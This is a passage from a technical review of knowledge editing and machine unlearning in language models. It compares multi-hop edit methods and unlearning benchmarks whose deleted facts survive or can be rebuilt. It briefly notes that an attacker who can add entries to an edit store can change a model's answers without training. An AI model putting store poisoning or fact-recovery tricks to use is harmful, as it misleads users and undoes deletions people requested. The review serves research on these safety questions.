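Most of IRAKE's lead comes from searching first. Removing the guiding question lowered its accuracy on the mixed set with all edits from 55.2% to 42.1%, while removing the worked cases lowered it only to 51.6%. The gain from the worked cases may be partly an artefact. They come from a pool of 9,218, the same size as the whole false-edit part of MQuAKE, so some of them may be test cases. IRAKE is also slower than PokeMQA, taking 14.6 seconds per case compared with 5.4.

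Many edits still go unused. With Llama 3, the search before splitting found only 56% of the edits the questions needed. GPT-4o-mini found 63%, yet its final accuracy was lower, at 46.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that some models are too sceptical of false edits. If an edit says that the capital of the United Kingdom is Angri, a model may generate a question about whether this is correct instead of moving on to the next hop. They counted 279 such expressions of doubt from Llama 3 and 335 from GPT-4o-mini. A comparison of three models can't establish the cause, but their explanation fits another of their results. Guiding the split with the edited fact worked less well (50.2%) than guiding it with the question alone (55.2%).

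### Longer chains

The fall on four-hop questions could come from the length of the chain or the number of edits, since every fact in those chains has changed. *FAME* (Zeng, Shan and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reports scores separately for each chain length, using real facts to correct outdated or mistaken answers. Its method, SKEME, extracts the main entity from a question, looks it up in a local copy of a knowledge base such as Wikidata, and puts the most relevant facts into the prompt. IKE, an earlier method, also supplies facts in the prompt.

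| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.5% | 13.5% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| MEMIT | 17.6% | 24.7% | 13.6% | 6.0% |
| MeLLo | 27.0% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| IKE | 33.2% | 23.7% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| SKEME | 96.0% | 78.6% | 42.7% | 16.7% |

SKEME outperforms MeLLo partly because its lookup is better and partly because it can also retrieve unedited facts. MeLLo stores only edits, so the model must recall all other facts.

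Errors that build up at a constant rate can't explain SKEME's decline. If each hop succeeded independently with probability $p$, an accuracy of 96% on two hops would mean

$$p = \sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98, \qquad p^5 \approx 0.90,$$

so about 90% of five-hop questions should have come out right, and only 16.7% did. Difficulty in splitting the question doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Zeng and colleagues turned the same chains into conversations that ask for one hop at a time, SKEME scored 94.6% on two hops and 18.1% on five. Perhaps the lookups themselves get harder further along a chain, but the scores alone can't show this.

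These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that were not trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which should make splitting a question easier, but they may also have more opportunity to question a false edit. *Reason-KE++* (2025) identifies two further problems with methods that split questions and look up edits. These methods have trouble ensuring that each intermediate step is correct, and they often don't account for the irrelevant edits that a realistic store would contain. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) addresses the first problem by generating example chains of thought that must strictly follow the supplied edits. It also creates examples where the model must first find the relevant edit in a passage of ordinary text.

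*EngramEdit* (2026) puts the store inside the model, as a memory whose entries activate when particular sequences of words appear. On 3,000 MQuAKE cases, writing out the steps improved its accuracy at two, three and four hops, but reduced the accuracy of three competing methods, including a form of fine-tuning, at every length. The proposed explanation is that each step the model writes contains words that activate the updated entry. Accuracy again fell as the chains grew longer.

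### What stays in the weights

A store makes it easy to change a fact again. When Lennon replaces Elvis as the performer of "Imagine", the editor replaces one sentence and has no consequences to correct in the model, because the method never trained any into it. But the editor must remove the old sentence. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially after only two edits to the same fact for every method except SKEME, which overwrites the old entry. They suggest that the other store-based methods may keep both versions, which then conflict. Methods that leave the weights alone can also have side effects. MeLLo lowered GPT-3.5's score on unrelated questions by 17 points.

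The old premise and any stored conclusions remain in the weights. If someone runs the model without the store, it will again name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as the performer's spouse. The same can happen with the store attached if the model answers the two-hop question without splitting it. This may be acceptable for updating facts if one organization controls both the model and the store. Even then, as *PokeMQA* warns, an attacker who can add entries to the store can change the model's answers without any training.

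These methods are much less useful for deleting facts. An entry could include an instruction not to say who performed "Imagine", but anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without that entry and recover the fact. The entry would also have to describe the fact it is meant to hide. Removing the fact itself requires changing the weights, and a conclusion stored separately may remain after its premise is removed.

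## Whether consequences survive when a premise is deleted

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and the model stops naming him when asked who performed it. If it still answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the performer's spouse, anyone who knows about Ono's marriages can guess the deleted fact. This example is hypothetical, but several groups have run the same kind of test with other facts, making a model unlearn a premise and then asking it questions that depend on that premise.

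### Unlearning one link of a chain

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) used the original facts from MQuAKE and ignored the edits. In their main experiment, they unlearned 523 single facts, about 5% of the total. The multi-hop questions that depend on such facts have 2.3 hops on average, and usually one of those hops is an unlearned fact.

They compared *gradient ascent*, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted statements, with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains it to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which only pushes down the unwanted answers, measured against the original model. Each method ruined the models when used alone, so Choi and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on facts the model should keep:

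$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The table shows how often the right answer was the model's top-ranked prediction.

| Model | Method | Unlearned facts | Multi-hop questions that need them | Other multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| | Gradient ascent | 66.8% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| | DPO | 65.4% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
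| | NPO | 66.8% | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | None | 89.1% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| | Gradient ascent | 34.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| | DPO | 38.8% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| | NPO | 36.6% | 88.5% | 90.2% |

The Llama results are weak evidence about whether consequences survive, because the model retained two-thirds of the facts it was supposed to forget. Phi is a better test. It answered 81% to 91% of the dependent questions correctly, and even if every premise it retained had led to a correct answer, that would explain only about 40% of those correct answers.

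However, ranking the right answer first is a lenient test. When Llama had to write its answers, they matched the expected wording only 29% of the time on average, even before unlearning. Phi's written score on dependent questions fell from 53% to 27% after gradient ascent, but its score on other multi-hop questions fell almost as far, from 54% to 31%. On either measure, losing a premise lowered scores on dependent questions by only 3 or 4 points more than on the rest. Unlearning twice as many facts lowered Llama's accuracy on dependent questions further, but it also lowered accuracy on the others, which Choi and colleagues attribute to general forgetting.

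Some of the surviving answers may be guesses. Asked for the continent of the Castres Olympique team's country of origin, the original Llama named the United Kingdom instead of France but still answered "Europe". The design makes such guesses easier because any fact used in more than two multi-hop questions was among the facts to keep. This probably protected widely used second-hop facts, such as a country's continent. After gradient ascent, though, the model answered the Castres question with "France" and then "Europe", so in this case it seems to have kept the whole chain.

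### Refusing instead of forgetting

Choi and colleagues responded with MUNCH, a procedure that decides whether to answer a multi-hop question:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into single hops, such as "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" and "What is the birthplace of that person?"
2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers each subquestion in turn.
3. The unlearned model calculates how unlikely it finds each answer.
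4. If any answer is too unlikely, MUNCH refuses the whole question. Otherwise it returns the last answer.

For subquestion $q_i$ and answer $a_i$, the uncertainty is

$$u_i = -\log p_{\theta'}(a_i \mid q_i),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the unlearned weights. MUNCH refuses if any $u_i$ exceeds a threshold, which Choi and colleagues chose by comparing scores for forgotten and retained facts. To save computation, it first checks each subquestion against a stored list of the unlearned facts.

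With MUNCH, Llama's accuracy on dependent questions fell from about 90% to 7%. Its accuracy on the other multi-hop questions also fell, from 93–95% to 81–86%, because the procedure sometimes refuses harmless questions.

MUNCH blocks answers but removes nothing from the weights, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Like an edit store, it offers no protection once someone else has the weights, and it needs a complete copy of the original model to run.

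### Unlearning the output but not the fact

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 664 facts about 200 famous people and 1,714 two-hop questions that start from those facts. The deleted fact is always the first hop. For instance, a model that has unlearned Tom Cruise's country of citizenship should no longer be able to say which continent his country of citizenship is in. Each question offers three answers, and training stopped once accuracy on the unlearned facts fell to chance, one third.

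Their two-hop score rewards forgetting and retention together. If $A_f$ is accuracy on questions that depend on unlearned facts and $A_t$ is accuracy on the others, then

$$\text{MA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - A_f) + A_t\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_t - A_f = 2\,\text{MA} - 100.$$

The score can't show how many consequences survived, but it does give the gap between the two kinds of question. A clean deletion should open a wide gap:

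| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −2.7 points | 1.1 | −3.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retention | 6.4 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| DPO, trained to refuse | −0.7 | 8.0 | −6.0 |
| KLUE | 16.3 | 8.0 | 21.0 |

No existing method produced a gap of more than 11 points in any of the three models. KLUE, the method *FaithUn* introduces, did better in the two Gemma models.

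KLUE addresses unlearning methods that can pass the direct test by making an answer less likely regardless of the question. When gradient ascent with retention removed the fact that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the model's probability for "Los Angeles" as the singer Jamie Grace's birthplace also fell, from 56% to 26%. In the "Imagine" example, such a method would make the model less likely to output "John Lennon", but the model could still represent him internally and identify his spouse.

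To avoid this, KLUE scores how much each neuron $i$ contributes to the answer $a$ for its own question $q$. It then subtracts the neuron's average contribution to the same answer after $N$ unrelated questions $q'$:

$$I_i = A_i(q,a) - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{q'} \max\big(0, A_i(q',a)\big).$$

It changes only the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Without the subtraction, the gap in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 16.3 points to 2.5. This supports the idea that ordinary unlearning often changes the output but leaves the premise usable, although 5% of the dataset is only about 33 premises.

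KLUE may also hide some knowledge. After Gemma had unlearned Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship with gradient ascent and retention, it gave the right currency for her country a probability of 58%, the same as before unlearning. With KLUE, the probability was 22%, which is below the 33% or so that a model lacking the information should give each of the three options.

### When the deleted fact is the last hop

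In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) made models unlearn everything about a person, such as Stephen King, then asked questions whose answer was that person. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one hop, and "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two. *GONE* (2026) also builds multi-hop questions whose answer is the deleted object.

After deletion, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 20.1% of one-hop, 27.0% of two-hop and 33.9% of three-hop questions correctly, averaged over twelve deletion methods. The original model was less accurate on questions with more hops, so the differences are larger when measured as shares of its original accuracy, at 20%, 28% and 40%.

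Shah and colleagues looked for the cause using Patchscopes. In the original model, King's name appeared mostly in the middle layers for direct questions. For two-hop questions, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. The researchers suggest that unlearning damages the route used for direct questions but misses the later lookup used for two-hop questions. This would fit a second copy of the fact in the upper layers.

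Another of their results fits this less well. Prompting the models to solve two-hop questions step by step left average accuracy at 26.9%. Once a model has written "*The Shining*", the last step is almost the same as asking the direct question, so accuracy should have fallen towards 20% if only a deeper copy had survived. The longer prompt may have mattered more than the depth of the copy, since it looks less like the text used for unlearning.

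### Six kinds of reasoning

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested more ways of reaching an unlearned fact. They built questions from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books and ran six methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, the methods were:

- RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for unwanted text
- task vectors, which subtract the weight change that learning the facts would cause
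- PALU, which evens out the model's top choices where a sensitive answer begins
- attention shifting, which turns attention away from important words in the unwanted text

Their measure, *forget quality*, is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

The table shows the share that remains, averaged over the 18 combinations of model and method. The examples are adapted from the benchmark.

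| Question type | Example | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is Louis Joseph's country of citizenship? | 56% |
| Chain | On which continent is his country of citizenship? | 57% |
| Applying a rule | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | 64% |
| Reversing a rule | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X doesn't. What follows? | 66% |
| Elimination | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, but not Scrimgeour. Who is it? | 61% |
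| Alias | The direct question, using another name for the subject | 53% |
| Shared property | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 47% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that some reasoning paths resist unlearning much more than ordinary chains. But in the three types with the highest averages, the questions include some of the premises needed to answer them. The elimination and reversed-rule examples can be solved by logic alone, and the Seeker question already states Harry's position, so a model could answer these even after a perfect deletion.

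The chains are the clearest test of composed facts, and they survived about as often as the direct answers, doing better in 10 of the 18 combinations and worse in 8. The results varied widely. For Llama, accuracy on chains fell to 17% of its original level after gradient ascent but rose to 116% after attention shifting. So the large difference Choi and colleagues found between premises and consequences doesn't seem to be general. Their ranking test may explain part of it.

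These figures need some caution because the discussion reports a forget quality of 93% for PALU on MQuAKE with Llama, well above any of the scores underlying the table. PALU also halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test, so a low survival rate can mean the model has become worse at reasoning.

Qian and colleagues also used three tests to try to recover the apparently forgotten answers without giving the model new information. The tests recovered between 0% and 96% of the answers, depending on the model, unlearning method and test. After gradient ascent, one test recovered 78% to 89% of answers across all three models. Recovery rates were higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Many of the premises were therefore still in the weights when the models failed to state them.

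### Three causes of survival

If "Yoko Ono" survives the deletion of the performer of "Imagine", and the model didn't guess, there are three main explanations.

**The model stored the conclusion directly.** Its weights link the song to Ono, and nothing in the deletion targets that link.

A second copy of the premise may remain in the upper layers or be tied to a different wording. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues point out in *From Chaos to Clarity* that facts a model should forget can also appear in the data it should keep. Training on that data during unlearning could reinforce the premise.

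**Unlearning suppressed the premise without removing it.** *Erase or Hide?* describes unlearning that adds a negative influence on the answer and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The order of a model's training can also affect how broadly the suppression applies. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), models from four of six training sequences suppressed only one wording of a response, while models from the other two also suppressed a paraphrase.

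The model might also rebuild the premise from related facts, which deep unlearning tries to prevent.

Asking the direct question and the two-hop question can't separate these causes, because all three predict a failure on the first and "Yoko Ono" on the second. Further tests could, if they work as intended:

| Test after the deletion | Conclusion stored directly | Second copy of the premise | Premise suppressed |
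|---|---|---|---|
| Edit Lennon's spouse to Priscilla Presley, then ask for the performer's spouse | Yoko Ono | Priscilla Presley | Priscilla Presley |
| Ask for a fact about the performer that no training text links to the song | No answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Cancel the negative influence, then ask who performed the song | No answer | No answer | John Lennon |

The first test works only if the edit changes the copy of the spouse fact that the model uses for second hops, and many editing methods miss that copy. The second avoids this problem but needs searchable training data, or a close substitute like the one used for SOCRATES. The third requires researchers to find what unlearning added. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026) partly does this by intervening on attention routes to show that they carry much of the unwanted knowledge, but it doesn't test composed questions.

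Small models trained from scratch would allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers could train one model on the premises and the conclusion and another on the premises alone, then make both unlearn the same premise. If the conclusion survived more often in the first model, that model probably stored it directly. Researchers would still need to check for an unnamed version of the premise, since small models can learn composed answers without being trained on the atomic facts.

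The studies by Choi, Yang, Shah, Qian and their colleagues do not include this comparison or the first two tests in the table. The recovery rates and the KLUE results are good evidence that suppression is common. The evidence for a second copy is weaker, and none of the four studies measures how many surviving answers come from direct storage.

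## Whether a deleted fact can be rebuilt from what remains

Deletion can also fail in the opposite direction, when a deleted conclusion can be rebuilt from its remaining premises. If a model unlearns only that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, a user can still ask it who performed the song and whom he married, then combine the answers even if the model can't.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this problem into a definition and a test. They start from the set of facts $\mathcal{K}$ that a model knows and a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$. One rule is

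$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \land (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y),$$

which means that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) They write the deductive closure, or everything that follows from the facts, as $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$. If an unlearning method aimed at a fact $k$ removes the set of facts $U$, it *deeply unlearns* $k$ when

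$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

Removing everything would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set* $U^*$. Removing $U^*$ makes $k$ underivable, but putting back any part of it makes $k$ derivable again. A target can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

### One family by hand

Their running example is a fictional family. The target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and that Xavier's wife is Camila. Suppose the rules include the one above and another that turns "Xavier's wife is Camila" into "Camila's husband is Xavier".

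| Facts deleted | What the remaining facts imply | Deep unlearning? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The husband and father facts give the target | No |
| Target, father | Nothing about Wyatt | Yes, minimal |
| Target, husband | The wife fact restores the husband fact, which gives the target with the father fact | No |
| Target, husband, wife | Nothing about Camila | Yes, minimal |
| All four | Nothing | Yes, but not minimal |

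So we can protect the target by forgetting who Wyatt's father is, or by forgetting Camila's marriage in both directions. If the model also knew that Wyatt's mother is Camila, every minimal set would include that fact, because it implies the target by itself.

*Recall* measures how much of a minimal set a method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

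*Accuracy* is the share of all other facts that the model keeps, where $U^*$ is now the set that gave the highest recall:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(\mathcal{K} \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|\mathcal{K} \setminus U^*|}.$$

Suppose the model also stores Xavier's job, and a method removes the target, the husband fact and the job. The method has removed half of the smaller minimal set and two-thirds of the larger one, so its recall is 2/3. The model stored two facts outside the larger set, the father fact and the job, and the method kept only the father fact, so its accuracy is 1/2.

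The target can still be derived here at a recall of 2/3. The same is true at any recall below 1, because a method deeply unlearns a fact only if it removes at least one minimal set completely.

### Finding the minimal sets

Calculating recall exactly requires knowing all the minimal sets, and there can be many. If a target has ten separate derivations with two premises each, we can block each derivation by deleting either premise, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal sets. Real cases are messier because derivations share premises and some premises are themselves derivable. Wu and colleagues point out that finding the best set can be NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

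They therefore search for a varied sample of minimal sets:

1. Put the target on a deletion list.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every combination of facts that implies it.
3. If a combination has no fact on the list yet, add one of its facts at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each added fact, since the rules might otherwise restore it.
5. Go through the list in random order and put back any fact whose return doesn't make the target derivable.
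6. Start again with new random choices to find other sets.

The search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset. If it misses the best set, the reported recall is too low.

### The test on invented families

Wu and colleagues' dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people over four generations. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deriving family facts from each other. They first considered real knowledge bases but found too many gaps, such as a country listed as another's neighbour but not the reverse.

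They fine-tuned four models to memorize the whole dataset, then unlearned 55 family facts, one at a time. They tried gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, which lowers the probability of words that become more likely after extra training on the target. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns, such as the number of training steps. The table shows average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

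| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

In the best case, trying to remove one fact made the model lose 23% of the facts it should have kept, or about 160 facts. The target may still have been derivable from what remained, since a recall of 0.8 doesn't rule that out. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage.

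The comparison is a bit unfair to the methods, because they trained only on the target fact. They weren't given the premises to remove, so those premises could disappear only as a side effect. Family facts were damaged more than biographical ones, as we would expect if the damage spreads to similar facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they better capture how the facts are connected, but they don't test this.

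In another respect, the test is too lenient, because it counts a fact as removed if the model no longer answers a direct question about it. Later recovery tests have shown that such facts can still be in the weights.

### Real facts and uncertain evidence

The EDU-RELAT rules are treated as certain, but most evidence about real people and places only makes a conclusion more likely. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this weaker support. They made Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B unlearn 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a large knowledge base built partly from Wikipedia.

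To find out what else a model knew, they started from the target's subject and asked the model about possible facts, following connections up to three steps towards the target's object. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept a fact if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer was at most 1 bit:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \leq 1.$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between "Yes" and one other answer is exactly at this limit. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the target from these facts alone. On 50 test cases, its scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

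In one case, unlearning made answers from Llama or Qwen less certain about whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, with entropy rising from 0.25 to 1.13. But the model still generated the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, and the judge could infer the deleted fact from them.

This is a good guess, but not a deduction, because a company can own a building that another architect designed. Once we count such evidence, there is no clear point at which to stop adding facts to the list to delete. Wei and colleagues found that even facts the model held with low confidence helped the judge.

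They report that unlearning looked at least 20% less effective in most settings once the judge could see the related facts. Some of these percentages mean little because the original effect was close to zero, so the best results are more informative. Among methods that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, the largest drop in the judge's score was 59% for Llama and 53% for Qwen. Methods with larger drops changed many more of the nearby answers.

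### Facts that no document states

The evidence can also be spread across so many documents that no single piece looks like a premise. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and an unnamed city identified only by a code. No training document said which city it was. The model could still say that it was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. They found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts.

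This differs from unlearning because the model worked out the city during training. The result shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not keep the model from learning it, but it doesn't show that a model would rebuild a deleted fact without further training.

It also shows how large a minimal set could become. Two exact distances usually leave two possible places on a map, and a third determines which is right. If a model had learned 100 exact distances to the hidden city, we would have to delete at least 98 of them, even though no single distance gives away the location. The two that remain might still be enough to find the city if only one of the two possible places has a city.

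### Blocking the question without removing the premises

*GONE*, a benchmark from March 2026, makes a model unlearn real facts by training it only on direct questions. It then uses reversed and multi-hop questions to test whether the deleted answer comes back. The paper also introduces NEDS, a method that uses NPO to suppress the target fact while training the model to keep up to ten related facts.

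The table shows how much of the right answer's wording the models still produced. For the retained facts, higher is better.

| Model | Method | Direct | Multi-hop | Reversed | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 93% | 89% | 90% | 73% |
| | NPO | 37% | 59% | 79% | 94% |
| | NEDS | 0% | 0% | 28% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 75% | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| | NPO | 1% | 0% | 27% | 72% |
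| | NEDS | 0% | 0% | 44% | 84% |

NEDS stops the models from giving the deleted answer to multi-hop questions. But it isn't deep unlearning by Wu and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't identify the premises that imply the target and may train the model to keep them. Someone could then ask for each premise separately and infer the target themselves. The test can't detect this because its retained facts were chosen so that the target can't be inferred from them.

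Mistral also did better on retained facts after NEDS than before any unlearning. It probably learned from the related questions how to phrase short answers, so this column measures more than what the model remembers.

### Cutting every path

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do go after the premises. Their method, DUMIC, appeared in September 2026 and has three stages:

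1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, ask the model for related facts and follow them towards the target's object. Also read names from the model's hidden states, in case it represents a relevant entity without mentioning it.
2. **Select.** Have another language model check whether the facts on each path really support the target, and keep only paths whose facts the original model knows.
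3. **Sever.** Choose a set of facts that breaks every remaining path at the lowest cost, and unlearn it together with the target.

The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it. If $u(t)$ is the confidence in fact $t$, DUMIC looks for

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ contains a fact from every path.}$$

This is a *minimum cut* problem, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly even in large graphs. It is easier than the general problem because each derivation is a path between two fixed entities. But a deleted premise could still be derived through a chain longer than the search allows.

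Reading hidden states raised the share of targets for which the search found at least one supporting path from 76% to 93% in Gemma 4 31B and from 91% to 96% in Qwen3.5 27B.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, choosing those with the most supporting paths. Their main score gives a path full marks if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in confidence in the path's weakest fact. With NPO as the unlearning method, the results were:

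| Facts unlearned | Qwen: path score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: path score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79% | 89% | 57% | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 97% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut (DUMIC) | 93% | 78% | 70% | 90% |

Gemma's perfect score is not meaningful, because the model also stopped giving its old answers to all nearby questions and scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut did not cause this collapse, and it still broke more paths than unlearning only the targets.

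Part of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. For Qwen, it unlearned 236 facts instead of 100. When Wang and colleagues gave target-only unlearning 236 examples too, its path score with NPO rose from 79% to 89%, three-quarters of the way to DUMIC's 93%. Across the five unlearning methods they tried, the extra examples accounted for a third to three-quarters of DUMIC's gain. DUMIC also changed more nearby answers than this larger target-only version did.

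Like a recall of 0.8, a high average over paths can still leave a deleted fact recoverable. Qwen had about 32 supporting paths per target. If the missing 7% of the score came from intact paths, about two paths would still lead to the target, and one is enough to rebuild it. Average scores also fell as the number of targets grew, from 99% with 50 targets to 92% with 100 and 73% with 200.

### What has to go, and who chooses

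In principle, deep unlearning often requires few extra deletions. For Qwen, the minimum cut added only 136 facts to the 100 targets, while deleting all the supporting facts would have added 516. Some facts in EDU-RELAT need more than ten deletions, but that is still far fewer than the 160 or so lost in the best result. Most of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from imprecise methods, which damage facts that nobody needed to remove. Better unlearning methods could reduce that part of the loss, but they wouldn't help in a case like the distances to Paris, where almost all the evidence has to be removed.

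The calculation also depends on what the questioner already knows. If $E$ is a set of facts available elsewhere, such as in a public marriage register, a safer requirement would be

$$k \notin \Omega\big((\mathcal{K} \setminus U) \cup E,\ \mathcal{R}\big).$$

If Camila's marriage is on the public register, deleting it from the model does not protect the target fact, so the fact about Wyatt's father has to be deleted instead. If both facts are public, no deletion from the model can keep the target secret, though it may still make the target harder to find.

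When several minimal sets would work, Wu and colleagues score them all by the same formula, while DUMIC favors deleting facts to which the model assigns lower confidence. Neither approach accounts for whom a fact concerns or who might need it. If Camila asks a company to remove the fact that she has a child, the chosen set might include the fact of who Wyatt's father is, although neither Wyatt nor Xavier asked for its removal. Deleting the fact of her marriage instead would at least limit the loss to a fact about Camila and her husband, and she could reasonably have a say in it.

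The developer has to make the final change, but model confidence is a poor reason for deleting one person's facts rather than another's. DUMIC's formula would work just as well with other penalties. A developer could set a high penalty for deleting facts about people who haven't asked for any deletion, or facts that matter to the public, such as who owns a company. A regulator or court may be better placed to set those penalties than the company that trained the model.
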